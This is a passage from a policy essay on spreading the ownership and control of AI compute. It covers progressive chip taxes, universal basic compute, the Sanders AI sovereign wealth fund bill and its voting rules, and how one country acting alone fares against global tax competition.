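A flat tax can make incomes much more equal without changing who controls the AI labor. Suppose an economy has two people and 100 chips, one person owns 90 chips and the other owns 10, and each chip earns $1. A 50 percent tax, with the revenue split equally, changes their incomes from $90 and $10 to $70 and $30, but the first person still directs 90 percent of the AI labor. Growiec and colleagues likewise conclude that taxes on capital and compute reduce income inequality but leave ownership unchanged.

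Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, companies would have to buy a permit for every new chip or robot, and citizens would share the proceeds. Selling permits works much like a compute tax that owners pay in advance. It is harder to evade because the government collects the money before anyone builds the hardware, but the richest companies could still buy the most permits.

If smaller owners have thinner margins, a flat tax may even increase concentration by driving some of them out. A progressive tax, with higher rates for larger fleets, would counter this. Suppose each year an owner pays nothing on its first million H100-equivalents, 5 percent of the value of the next million, and 15 percent of the value of the rest. At $40,000 per H100-equivalent, owners with the rounded holdings from the end of 2025 would owe the following amounts.

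| Holding (millions) | Yearly tax (billions) | Share of the fleet's value (percent) | Yearly tax on one more H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 | 10 | $6,000 |
| 3.5 | $11 | 7.9 | $6,000 |
| 2.5 | $5 | 5 | $6,000 |
| 2.25 | $3.5 | 3.9 | $6,000 |
| 0.85 (CoreWeave) | $0 | 0 | $0 |

The last column matters most for concentration. For the four largest owners, $6,000 a year is about 81 cents for each hour a chip is in use. In March 2026, an H100 on a one-year contract rented for $2.00 to $2.70 an hour. CoreWeave could undercut the four by about 81 cents an hour on every new chip. The 5 to 10 percent discount that big buyers get from Nvidia would save them only $2,000 to $4,000 per chip, once, when they buy it.

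The tax would still reduce concentration slowly. If the largest owner paid its 10 percent annual tax by buying fewer chips, and otherwise grew as fast as an untaxed competitor, its holdings would take more than six years to halve relative to that competitor's. In a severe shortage, chips might earn so much that the owner would pay the tax and keep buying. A company or billionaire who wanted AI labor for political purposes could also choose to pay the tax and keep the chips, whereas a cap would apply no matter how much they were willing to spend.

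A progressive tax would also need the same rules on subsidiaries and long leases as a cap would. Its thresholds would have to rise with the world's total compute, because otherwise CoreWeave could reach the top rate in about a year just by growing as fast as that total.

The tax in the table would raise $39.5 billion a year from four companies, or about $115 for every American. That would not replace anyone's wages, though revenue could grow quickly with the stock of chips. Drago and Laine's worry about states that depend on oil revenue applies here, because a government that depended on four taxpayers would have a reason to keep them large. If the tax spread compute widely enough that no owner held more than a million H100-equivalents, it would raise nothing. A government that wants both a lasting income and a wider spread of compute would need another source of revenue, such as a tax on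 consumption or rents, or it could take payment in shares and become an owner.

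## Spreading the ownership or use of compute

A government that accepts shares in AI companies as tax payments becomes a part-owner of those companies. It can keep the shares, give them to citizens, or sell them and hand out the money. Trammell and Ho rank such schemes by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income.

| Scheme | What people receive | What it gives them beyond money |
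|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Nothing new, though they can still elect the lawmakers who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or public services from a state-owned investment fund | Their government can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the company moves |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares or other assets | They vote and collect dividends themselves, without going through the state |
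| Universal basic capital with switches | Their own equipment and a device that controls it | They can redirect the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it |

The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than millions of small shareholders acting separately.

They admit that a "kill switch" might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed one would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. They include it to show how far control over a machine could go. The owner of a switch can act without the court and police that a shareholder needs when the company ignores them.

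Citizens could also use switches that turn off compute in place of strikes. In the invented economy with 100,000 units of compute, a general strike would cut output by only 1 percent. If citizens held switches for half the compute and used them all, output would fall by about half, from 9,182 to 4,636. With switches for only a tenth of the compute, they could still cut output by 10 percent.

That leverage would fade unless new chips had switches too. If the total kept doubling every nine months, switches that covered half of all chips at first would cover about 3 percent after three years. A hacker who gained control of the switches could threaten the whole country, and a ruler with obedient AI police could have the switches removed.

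People could also buy shares with a cash income, so a government needs a reason to give them shares instead. Trammell and Ho mention that people might save too little or invest badly, and that a large fund can manage investments more cheaply than millions of individuals can. Their other reason, the most relevant to power, is that if concentrated ownership lets the richest people dominate politics, everyone who holds shares protects their neighbors a little as well as themselves. Someone choosing between shares and a holiday would probably not consider the benefit to their neighbors.

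Growiec and colleagues prefer distributing capital to distributing cash, partly because capital keeps up with growth. Shares rise in value along with the economy, without any new decision by lawmakers. If a government paid everyone a tenth of the average income and never raised the amount, the payment would be worth only 1.6 percent of the average income after ten years of 20 percent annual growth. A law could link the payment to total capital income, but capital owners would have a reason to lobby against the link.

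### A slice of compute for everyone

On a podcast in 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wondered whether the future might look like "universal basic compute", with everyone getting a share of the compute behind a future GPT model to use, resell or donate to cancer research. TechSpot notes that he never went into further detail.

Altman once backed an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. But in an interview on April 30, 2026, he said he no longer believed in a universal basic income as strongly as he once did, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now favors collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks objects in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that such private schemes would make people dependent on companies. For example, OpenAI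 could change the terms of its slices of compute unless a law or contract prevented it.

Dividing the world's compute equally would give each person little today. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, or one for every 410 people. Each person's share would be 21 hours of chip time a year, worth $43 before costs at $2 an hour.

Both the number of chips and the price have risen since then. If the total has kept doubling every nine months, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, or one chip for every 166 of the world's 8.3 billion people. At $2.35 an hour, the middle of March's price range for one-year H100 contracts, each person's share of 53 hours a year would bring in about $124.

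Costs would take most of this. When the GB300 chip discussed earlier rents at its break-even price, running it takes a fifth of the income and replacing it after six years takes another 58 percent. If the same proportions applied here, a person could spend about $27 of the $124 each year and still have enough to replace the chips. They could spend more if a shortage pushed rents above the break-even price.

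Altman's original wording covered only the compute behind one company's model, which suggests an even smaller share for each person. If all the compute that OpenAI used in December 2025 had been divided equally, each person would have received less than two hours a year, worth under $4.

For a slice to bring in $10,000 a year before costs, its value would have to grow 80-fold. That would take about five years if compute kept doubling every nine months and the hourly price stayed the same. It would take about eight years if the price fell 30 percent a year, and about 19 years if it halved every year. If the price fell 60 percent a year, the slice would hardly gain value, because cheaper chip time would cancel out nearly all the growth in compute.

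A person's slice of compute might become useful even if its price fell. If replacing a worker takes 10^16 operations per second, or about five H100s, each slice could do one full-time worker's job after about seven years of growth at the recent pace. If the requirement were ten times lower or higher, this would take about five or ten years. People could then put their slices to work for them, but the slices would earn little if AI labor had become very cheap.

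Most people would probably sell their chip time, often to the same companies that use most of it now. Universal basic compute would then work like a cash income that rose and fell with the price of compute, except that people could refuse to sell. If they sold their chip time month by month, they could withhold it from a company they objected to, much as workers withhold their labor. They would lose that power if they signed their chip time away for years at a time.

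### Public computing facilities

A government can also build its own data center and give people time on it. The users don't own the chips, and the government or the data center's managers decide who gets access.

A California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would support research and give more people access to computing. The cluster would be within the University of California if possible. But the 14-member group can't form until the legislature provides money, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. The group's report is due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no filing.

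In January 2024, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, began piloting a national AI research resource, which gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on machines that companies contribute.

Facilities like these can help a university that can't afford to rent chips or can't find any during a shortage. They would have to be far larger to affect who controls most AI labor. The chips for a public fleet the size of CoreWeave's at the end of 2025 would cost about $34 billion, at $40,000 each, and would provide less than 2 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2026.

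### The Sanders bill

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI would owe a one-time tax. It would pay the tax in new shares, which would give the government half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund. Its existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

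The bill covers AI developers whose models took at least 10^25 operations to train, as well as AI data centers, the chips and other hardware inside them, and advanced robots. This broad definition would protect the fund if income moved from models to chips or from chips to robots. But the revenue threshold, like a tax on sales, would miss an owner who kept AI workers only for private use.

AI companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and only the new AI company would pay the tax. Google's search engine, for instance, could no longer have the same owner as its AI data centers. Jayapal's framework would separate chips from models, while the Sanders bill would let one company own both but no other kind of business.

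Many technology companies give founders a special class of shares with extra votes. The government would receive half of every class, so founders couldn't keep control by giving it only ordinary shares. When a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the government's fund an equal number. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's stake to 60 percent.

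An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. At most four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nobody who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years could serve, and former members would have to wait five years before taking a job at one.

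The commission would vote all the fund's shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders' profits. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune reports that Sanders plans to pay every American $1,000 a year from an expected 5 percent dividend. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per person, which is consistent with the planned payment.

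It is less clear that the companies could pay such a dividend. Private shareholders, who would own the other half, would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is slightly more than America's biggest technology companies are spending this year. OpenAI and Anthropic made no profit in 2025. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to cover its payments. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would shrink from 50 percent to 30 percent in ten years. It could borrow against the shares instead, but it would owe interest and could struggle to repay the loans if the share price fell.

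The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), although the broader idea has supporters in both parties and in the industry. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June Trump was planning to meet AI companies about giving Americans a stake, but that no legal mechanism for doing so existed. By July, Altman was floating the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to an American fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A 5 percent stake in the companies in the Sanders estimate would be worth $700 billion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $100.

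### The case for taking shares

The Sanders bill draws on a proposal in *Sharing the Algorithm*, where law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a tax payable in shares can do several things that cash taxes can't. It can apply to companies that aren't yet profitable, and they don't need cash to pay it. It captures part of a company's worldwide value, because a shareholder has a claim on everything the company earns. It also puts the public's representatives in the boardroom, where they can see internal information and object to decisions before the company carries them out.

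They also see the tax as compensation. AI developers trained their models on the writing, pictures and conversations of huge numbers of people, mostly without asking, and lawsuits will bring most of those people little or nothing. A legal settlement with Clearview, a facial recognition company, is a small precedent. It gave the people Clearview had harmed a 23 percent stake in the company.

The two professors expect companies to argue in court that the tax is an unconstitutional taking of property. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they point to a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. They also argue that issuing new shares dilutes existing ones but doesn't confiscate them. But they acknowledge that courts haven't decided whether shares are close enough to cash to count as an ordinary tax payment. The tax seems harder to defend when it is paid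 in shares of a private company, which have no daily market price, than in publicly traded shares.

The bill goes further than their original proposal by giving the government half of a company immediately. They wanted a stake too small to control a company, and they insisted on a one-time tax because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government a majority. At 5 percent a year, for example, it would own more than half of a company after 14 years.

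Polcz and Bearer-Friend have since defended the bill, including its 50 percent rate. In their Time article, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they wrote that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". There is interest in both parties, but a voluntary 5 percent stake and a compulsory 50 percent stake are too different for this to count as consensus.

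### Would ownership stay spread out?

If the government gave shares directly to citizens, many would sell them. Dividing $7 trillion of shares equally would give each American about $20,000 worth. Someone who needed money for rent or debts might reasonably sell right away. But if the shares returned 20 percent a year and the owner reinvested the income, the investment would be worth about $126,000 after ten years. Russia gave most of its citizens privatization vouchers in the early 1990s, and many soon sold them.

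Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. A ban on sales would need to cover disguised sales too, such as a loan that the borrower repays with all future dividends. The ban would hurt people who need money in an emergency. A government could reduce this harm by paying dividends monthly or allowing small loans against the next year's dividends. Universal basic compute has an advantage here, because a person who sells this month's chip time still gets next month's.

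Small shareholders also rarely vote. If citizens directly owned half of a company in equal parts and one in ten voted, together they would cast as many votes as an investor with 5 percent, and they would probably disagree with one another. Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a public fund because giving shares directly to people would lose most of the influence over companies that the tax is meant to provide.

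One alternative to a state fund is a 1994 plan by the economist John Roemer, which Growiec and colleagues mention. It combined mutual funds with coupons that gave people claims on companies. A modern version could let each person choose one of several competing funds to vote their shares, and switch if they disliked how it voted. Many people would never choose, so the law would have to divide their votes among the funds by some neutral rule. Otherwise the default fund would become almost as powerful as a state fund.

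Handing out hardware would likely be wasteful, since nobody can do much with a 166th of a chip. This is much less of a problem with shares or chip time, because a data center can have a million owners and still run as one facility, just as a public company does. People could also combine their slices for large jobs. If a million members of a trade union pooled theirs at the end of 2026, they would have about 6,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 1,200 AI workers at 10^16 operations per second each.

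Under pooling, the union would own the chips, but the company operating them could switch them off. The union would still need a model to run on them. Open-weight models would help, and so would a contract that guaranteed the union chip time and the right to move to another operator.

### Would investors keep building?

Investors who have lost half of a company to the state may expect to lose more. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* warns that investors might pull out in advance. A one-time tax on existing shares doesn't reduce the return on future investment, but no Congress can stop a later Congress from repeating the tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would reduce investment. They think the enormous rewards from AI would keep the industry growing, though they call this prediction speculative.

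A more definite problem with the bill is that whenever a company sold new shares, it would have to give the fund the same number for free. The private shareholders, old and new, would provide all the money and own only half of what it bought. If they put up $100 for a data center, it would have to be worth more than $200 for them to gain anything. Although the tax is described as one-time, it would discourage every later investment that a company paid for by selling shares. Companies would borrow instead, and young companies that lenders considered too risky would suffer most.

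The rule is meant to stop companies from shrinking the fund's stake by issuing shares to insiders. Lawmakers could keep it for cheap shares and exempt shares that outsiders buy at the market price. The fund would then own a smaller percentage of the company, but its shares would be worth as much as before. Alternatively, the fund could pay for half of each investment and keep half of the company.

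Windfall Trust also notes that the profits from AI may go to suppliers or to companies that use AI, rather than to AI developers. The bill covers many suppliers but not most companies that use AI. A smaller stake in every large company would be a safer source of income, since it would depend less on guessing which industry will profit most, but it would give the public less influence over the companies that control compute.

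### What a share lets its owner decide

Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers decide what the AI does. A small stake therefore gives almost no control over AI labor. Someone who owns half the shares has a great deal of control, but has to trust the directors and managers to exercise it.

With exactly half of a company's votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, and in practice it could usually win as well. If the owners of 80 percent of the private shares voted, the fund would cast 50 votes for every 40 from everyone else. The vote would tie only if the owners of every private share voted against the fund.

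Public ownership of a developer also doesn't determine whom its models obey. The fund's directors could vote for a rule that no model may help anyone seize power illegally, but they would rely on managers and engineers to carry it out. They would need staff who could inspect the models, and the bill lets the commission hire staff and outside experts. A stake in a developer that rents its chips may give the fund little leverage in a dispute with the chips' owner. The bill partly solves this by taking a half stake in each company.

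### The state as owner

A state fund reduces the power of private owners by moving it to the government. Under the Sanders bill, seven appointed officials would hold half the votes in every large American AI company. These companies include the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, which together held about 78 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the fund counted as the owner of all that compute, the concentration index would rise from around 1,300 to more than 6,000.

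That calculation treats half the votes as full control, so it overstates what the commission could ordinarily do. But a head of government with obedient AI seemed the most direct threat to democracy earlier, and a president who controlled the commission could legally replace the managers of the companies that supply that AI. No one could then count on one independent company to refuse an order that the others had accepted.

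The bill's safeguards against this are weaker than they look. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the bill models the commission on the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve 14-year terms that end at different times, so a president normally can't replace them all at once. The bill gives all seven commissioners unstaggered five-year terms. A president whose party led both houses of Congress could therefore choose the whole first commission, with four party members and three sympathetic independents. The limits on removing commissioners would help only if courts enforced them.

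The commission could reduce competition even without a political plot. The bill forbids it from coordinating competing companies, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's directors at every company have the same goals. American law bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The fund would use different people, but they would all answer to the same commission.

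A government with a large stake might also be reluctant to regulate companies it partly owns. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that the government can't stay neutral toward companies that it also buys from, taxes and investigates. Every government that taxes profits has this problem to some degree, but a 21 percent corporate tax plus half of what remains would give the government a claim on $60.50 of every $100 in taxable profit. If it owned part of only one developer, it would also have a reason to favor that developer over its rivals, as Windfall Trust warns.

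*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may see such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. The Sanders bill at least forbids using its fund to bail out a failing company.

Lawmakers could limit the government's power by changing how the public's shares vote. The table compares some possible rules for a 50 percent stake.

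| Voting rule | What the government could do | What the public would give up |
|---|---|---|
| The fund votes all its shares, as in the Sanders bill | Block most decisions and usually choose the directors | Nothing, if the fund serves the public |
| The fund votes at most 10 percent of the company's shares | Win only when many private shareholders agree | Most of its ability to overrule managers |
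| The fund's shares carry no votes | Nothing as a shareholder | All influence over the company |
| The fund can only veto certain decisions | Stop those decisions, but not order any others | Influence over everything else |
| Citizens choose who votes their shares | Little, unless most citizens pick funds loyal to it | Some ability to act together |

Under a version of the 10 percent rule, Norway's oil fund generally may not own more than a tenth of a company's voting shares. It also invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government doesn't use it to control the companies it regulates at home. An American AI fund couldn't invest only abroad, because most of the leading AI companies are American. With a 10 percent ceiling on its votes, it would cast a sixth of the total if every private shareholder voted.

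Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal between Trump and the companies to produce non-voting shares or a right to some of the revenue. They consider this a serious flaw, because the public would get money without any say, and a later administration could cancel the deal. Non-voting shares would at least keep the president from choosing companies' managers. But a private deal could give the government informal influence that wouldn't appear in any voting rule, since each company would know its treatment depended on staying friendly with the president.

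A limited veto seems the best of these rules for preventing a seizure of power, because its holder can block decisions but can't use it to give the orders a coup requires. The veto could cover mergers between large owners of compute, exclusive long-term leases, and changes to whose instructions a company's models follow. If several funds answered to different groups of citizens and each had a veto, a president who wanted such a change would have to win over all of them. These vetoes would slow ordinary business, so they would have to cover only a few kinds of decisions.

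Voting rules don't help if managers never put a decision to a vote. A president and a chief executive could secretly agree to change a model's instructions, and shareholders might find out only afterward. The government can also pressure a company without owning any of it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that orders from the executive branch forced Anthropic to abruptly take its Fable model offline. Voting rules can keep public ownership from adding much to the government's power over a company, but they can't reduce the power it already has.

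## Whether one country can act alone

A government that caps compute, taxes it or takes shares in its owners may drive those owners elsewhere. Ostertag argues that an American compute tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide, since Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates are already attracting data centers. A country that restrains its own companies may also fall behind rivals that don't. How serious these problems are depends on which country acts and what its companies would have to move.

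### Where the compute is

The United States has far more AI compute on its territory than any other country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone there. China has received about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself, and all other countries roughly 18 percent. Epoch estimated these shares from customs records in October 2026. By the official count, Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's compute, and smuggling probably explains much of the gap between that figure and the 10 percent. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total.

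Compute can be located in one country and owned by a company from another, as with Microsoft's data centers in Ireland. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that location and ownership can differ greatly. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but the report records only one activity on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither ownership nor location by itself gives a government control. The United States has both for most of the world's compute, so it has more options than any other country.

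### Falling behind a rival

A cap on how much compute each owner can hold would not necessarily reduce a country's total. If Google had to sell chips to other American companies, the chips could stay where they are. A cap of 10 percent of the world's compute would still let one American company own about as much as all of China.

A tax could slow construction, but America's lead in chips would take years to disappear. Suppose China's compute doubled every nine months, while a very heavy tax slowed America's growth to one doubling a year. China would need about eight and a half years to catch up. If the United States added no chips at all, China would need just over two years. It may take even longer, because Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

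The lead looks smaller when software is included. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a sevenfold advantage in chips equals only about 13 months of algorithmic progress. A tax that held back American research could therefore matter more than one that held back construction. Countries such as Britain and France have much less room for error, because losing a few large data centers could eliminate a large part of their compute.

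### What can move, and how fast

Profits are the easiest thing for a company to move abroad. Wossnig (2026) points out in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that a British customer of OpenAI signs a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary or its American parent, so OpenAI records the profit outside Britain. A developer can also transfer the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the rest of the company for using them. Moving a headquarters takes longer, but Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative companies tend to move toward lower tax rates.

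A company that would not move a working data center abroad can still build its next one there. Because capacity doubles about every nine months, where companies build new data centers soon determines where most compute is. If half the new chips that would normally go to the United States went elsewhere, the US share of the world's compute would fall from 72 to 54 percent in nine months and to about 38 percent in three years, even if no existing chip moved.

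Such a rapid shift is unlikely for now because getting electricity for a new site can take time. The GB300 chip discussed earlier earned up to $58,100 a year in rent, while a 4 percent tax on it came to $3,160. At that rate, if building abroad delayed the chip by four months, its owner would lose more rent than the tax would take in six years. Once chips are plentiful, however, that rent disappears, and saving 42 cents on an hour of computing that costs $3.05 becomes a good reason to leave.

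Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile as automation advances. A factory today needs skilled workers nearby, but robots could build and run one almost anywhere, perhaps at sea or in space. Customers would remain the hardest thing to move. A hospital in Lyon, for example, won't leave France to avoid a tax on the AI it uses.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | The company builds its next data center abroad | The company moves its headquarters abroad | A foreign company sells AI from chips abroad |
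|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips in the country | The new chips don't count | No change | Not covered |
| Cap on domestic companies' worldwide holdings | The new chips count | The company escapes | Not covered |
| Tax on chips in the country | The new chips are untaxed | No change | Untaxed |
| Tax where customers use AI | No change | No change | Taxed |
| Shares already transferred | The public keeps its stake | The public keeps its stake | Not covered |

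A tax collected where customers use AI is the hardest to escape by moving. Foreign and domestic suppliers pay the same tax, so suppliers gain nothing by moving abroad. About 170 countries already have a value-added tax, according to Bloomberg Government, and could extend it to any AI services it doesn't yet cover. A tax on use still misses companies that run open-weight models on their own chips. To find them, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, along with hardware that can report how companies use the chips. With these measures, the tax would need much of the same enforcement system as a cap.

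This tax raises money but gives the country no say over machines abroad, whereas owning shares gives it some. A public fund with half a company's votes could usually block a move of the headquarters, and it would still own half the company if the move went ahead. But founders who feared another transfer of shares could start their next company in a different country, and the public might then own half of the older AI companies and none of the new ones that overtake them.

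A national cap normally doesn't apply to foreign owners, so chips that Google couldn't buy might go to a company in the Gulf. The United States could prevent some of this by blocking chip shipments to any foreign company over the limit. The American companies Nvidia and Google design most of the world's AI chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. No other country could limit so many foreign owners this way. Smuggling would weaken the rule, and foreign governments would probably object to an American limit on their companies.

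### The case for a global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can replace workers, a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on its income, will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax has to be progressive because a flat one takes the same share from everyone, so the fortunes of those who save most and earn the highest returns would still grow faster than everyone else's.

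Trammell and Patel prefer taxing capital to taxing consumption because the rich could postpone their spending until a friendlier government lowered the consumption tax, and because only redistributing capital would spread ownership of the machines. Land and other natural resources can't move abroad, but taxing them can't raise more than the small share of world income they earn. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth, probably more than it does today, because an automated economy grows by reinvesting. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, since people seem to care less about their heirs' money than their own and would cut their saving less in response.

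The tax has to be global because a single haven could undo it. Suppose a haven starts with 1 percent of the world's capital, and owners everywhere reinvest all their returns there. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the haven will hold half of the world's capital after about 14 years. At 20 percent this takes less than four years, and at 100 percent it takes about one year.

Today large countries can easily punish havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Switzerland's small population limited its economy and therefore its power to resist. A haven full of robots would not have that limit, and Trammell and Patel worry that it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it and even threaten them militarily. They have some hope that AI could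 catch cheating quickly and make threats of punishment more credible.

### What happened to the global minimum tax

The closest precedent is the minimum tax on corporate profits. In October 2021, 137 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries’ Tax* (2026).

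Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains how countries enforce the 15% minimum tax. If a company earns $100 in a haven with no corporate tax, the haven can collect $15 itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if that country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. A haven that charges nothing therefore gives up revenue without saving the company any money.

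More than 55 jurisdictions have adopted the global minimum tax, but President Trump rejected it on his first day back in office. Congress then drafted a measure, section 899, to punish countries that collected any shortfall in the tax from American companies. It suspended the threat only after France and Germany gave way in June 2025. In January 2026 the countries in the agreement exempted multinationals with American parents from collection by home countries and by other countries where they operate (EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026)). No other country has such an exemption so far.

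American companies instead face a 14 percent US minimum, which applies to the average tax rate on their foreign profits. A company that earns $100 in a haven with no tax and $100 in a country that charges 28 percent pays an average of 14 percent, so it may owe the United States nothing more. It still owes the haven $15 if the haven collects the 15 percent minimum. Bruegel counts 46 jurisdictions that collect it, including most low-tax ones.

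The agreement survived because countries could gain by enforcing it even when others refused. A capital tax could work the same way. If the United States didn't tax a company's chips, each country where the company had customers could tax a share of them in proportion to local sales. But the United States objected to this kind of collection, and it hosts most of the compute the tax would cover.

Even a perfectly enforced minimum tax would fall far short of what Trammell and Patel want. If capital earns 20 percent a year and its owner reinvests everything, a fortune doubles in 3.8 years without a tax and in 4.4 years with a 15 percent tax on the profit. The richest owners pay the same rate as everyone else, so the gap between them keeps growing. So far, countries have agreed only on a low minimum tax on profits, and they had to exempt the most powerful country among them to preserve the agreement.

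### Countries that own little compute

A country without leading AI companies could also lose ownership of many other assets. Wossnig simulates an economy like Britain's, with 2,000 households, in which robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. A foreign developer charges a license fee equal to a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce, or about 13 percent of national output. Companies deduct the fee as a cost, so corporate tax collects very little of it.

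The developer spends its fee income on shares in the country's companies. As a rough illustration, if a country invested 20 percent of its output each year and the developer paid for 13 of those 20 percentage points, the developer would finance 65 percent of new capital. In the simulation, the foreign-owned share of the capital stock levels off near 70 percent. It reaches 82 percent if the developer can raise its prices as automation advances, and 95 to 99 percent if AI production also takes over a growing share of the economy.

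These figures depend heavily on an assumption about trade. In the basic model, the developer can spend its fees only on assets in the country. If it instead took all its fees home as goods, it would own none of the capital, though output would be about 30 percent lower because less money would go into domestic investment. Wossnig suggests that about half is a reasonable share to assume it takes home. The 70 percent figure is a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast, because the size of the fee is also an assumption about a future in which developers are very profitable.

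| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI (percent of output) | Foreign ownership of capital (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69 |
| 15 percent tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64 |
| 10 percent levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51 |
| 30 percent tax on license fees, paid out to citizens | 4.0 | 40 |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with servers at home | 5.2 | 48 |

Wossnig favors the levy on AI revenue, supported by a robot tax, domestic compute and a wealth tax. A public fund would invest most of the proceeds. The wealth tax would limit inequality only among residents, because it can't reach a developer in San Francisco. The tax on license fees does the most to limit foreign ownership, but its 30 percent rate is well above what tax treaties usually allow.

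In the simulation, moving 80 percent of the servers abroad leaves long-run revenue and ownership unchanged, because the simulation assumes that competition removes the extra profit from chips while the foreign model stays scarce. If good models were freely available and chips were scarce, a country would gain much more from having chips it could tax. Domestic servers also offer some protection against being cut off from abroad, provided the country has a model it can run on them.

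The AI levy also has drawbacks. Developers may offer less AI in a country that taxes them. If this response is moderate, Wossnig's levy and license-fee tax together cut long-run output by about a fifth. Developers can also shift their profits on paper. If they do so readily, revenue under the full set of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and foreign ownership rises from 34 to 48 percent. The country would need strict rules on where companies record their sales.

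American retaliation may be the greater obstacle. The United States treats taxes on digital services as discrimination against its companies. Under pressure, Canada repealed its tax, India dropped a similar levy and Italy agreed to change its own. Irwin and colleagues propose that a group of countries act together, citing the European Union, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But the EU made concessions on the minimum tax, partly because it feared retaliation.

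Countries could avoid that fight by supporting open-weight models. In the simulation, enough competition removes both the license fee and the foreign ownership it pays for, though it leaves nothing for the levy to tax. A country with savings could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's oil fund buys shares abroad. The shares would bring in income if AI profits rose, but they wouldn't keep the service running if the US government ordered an American company to cut it off.
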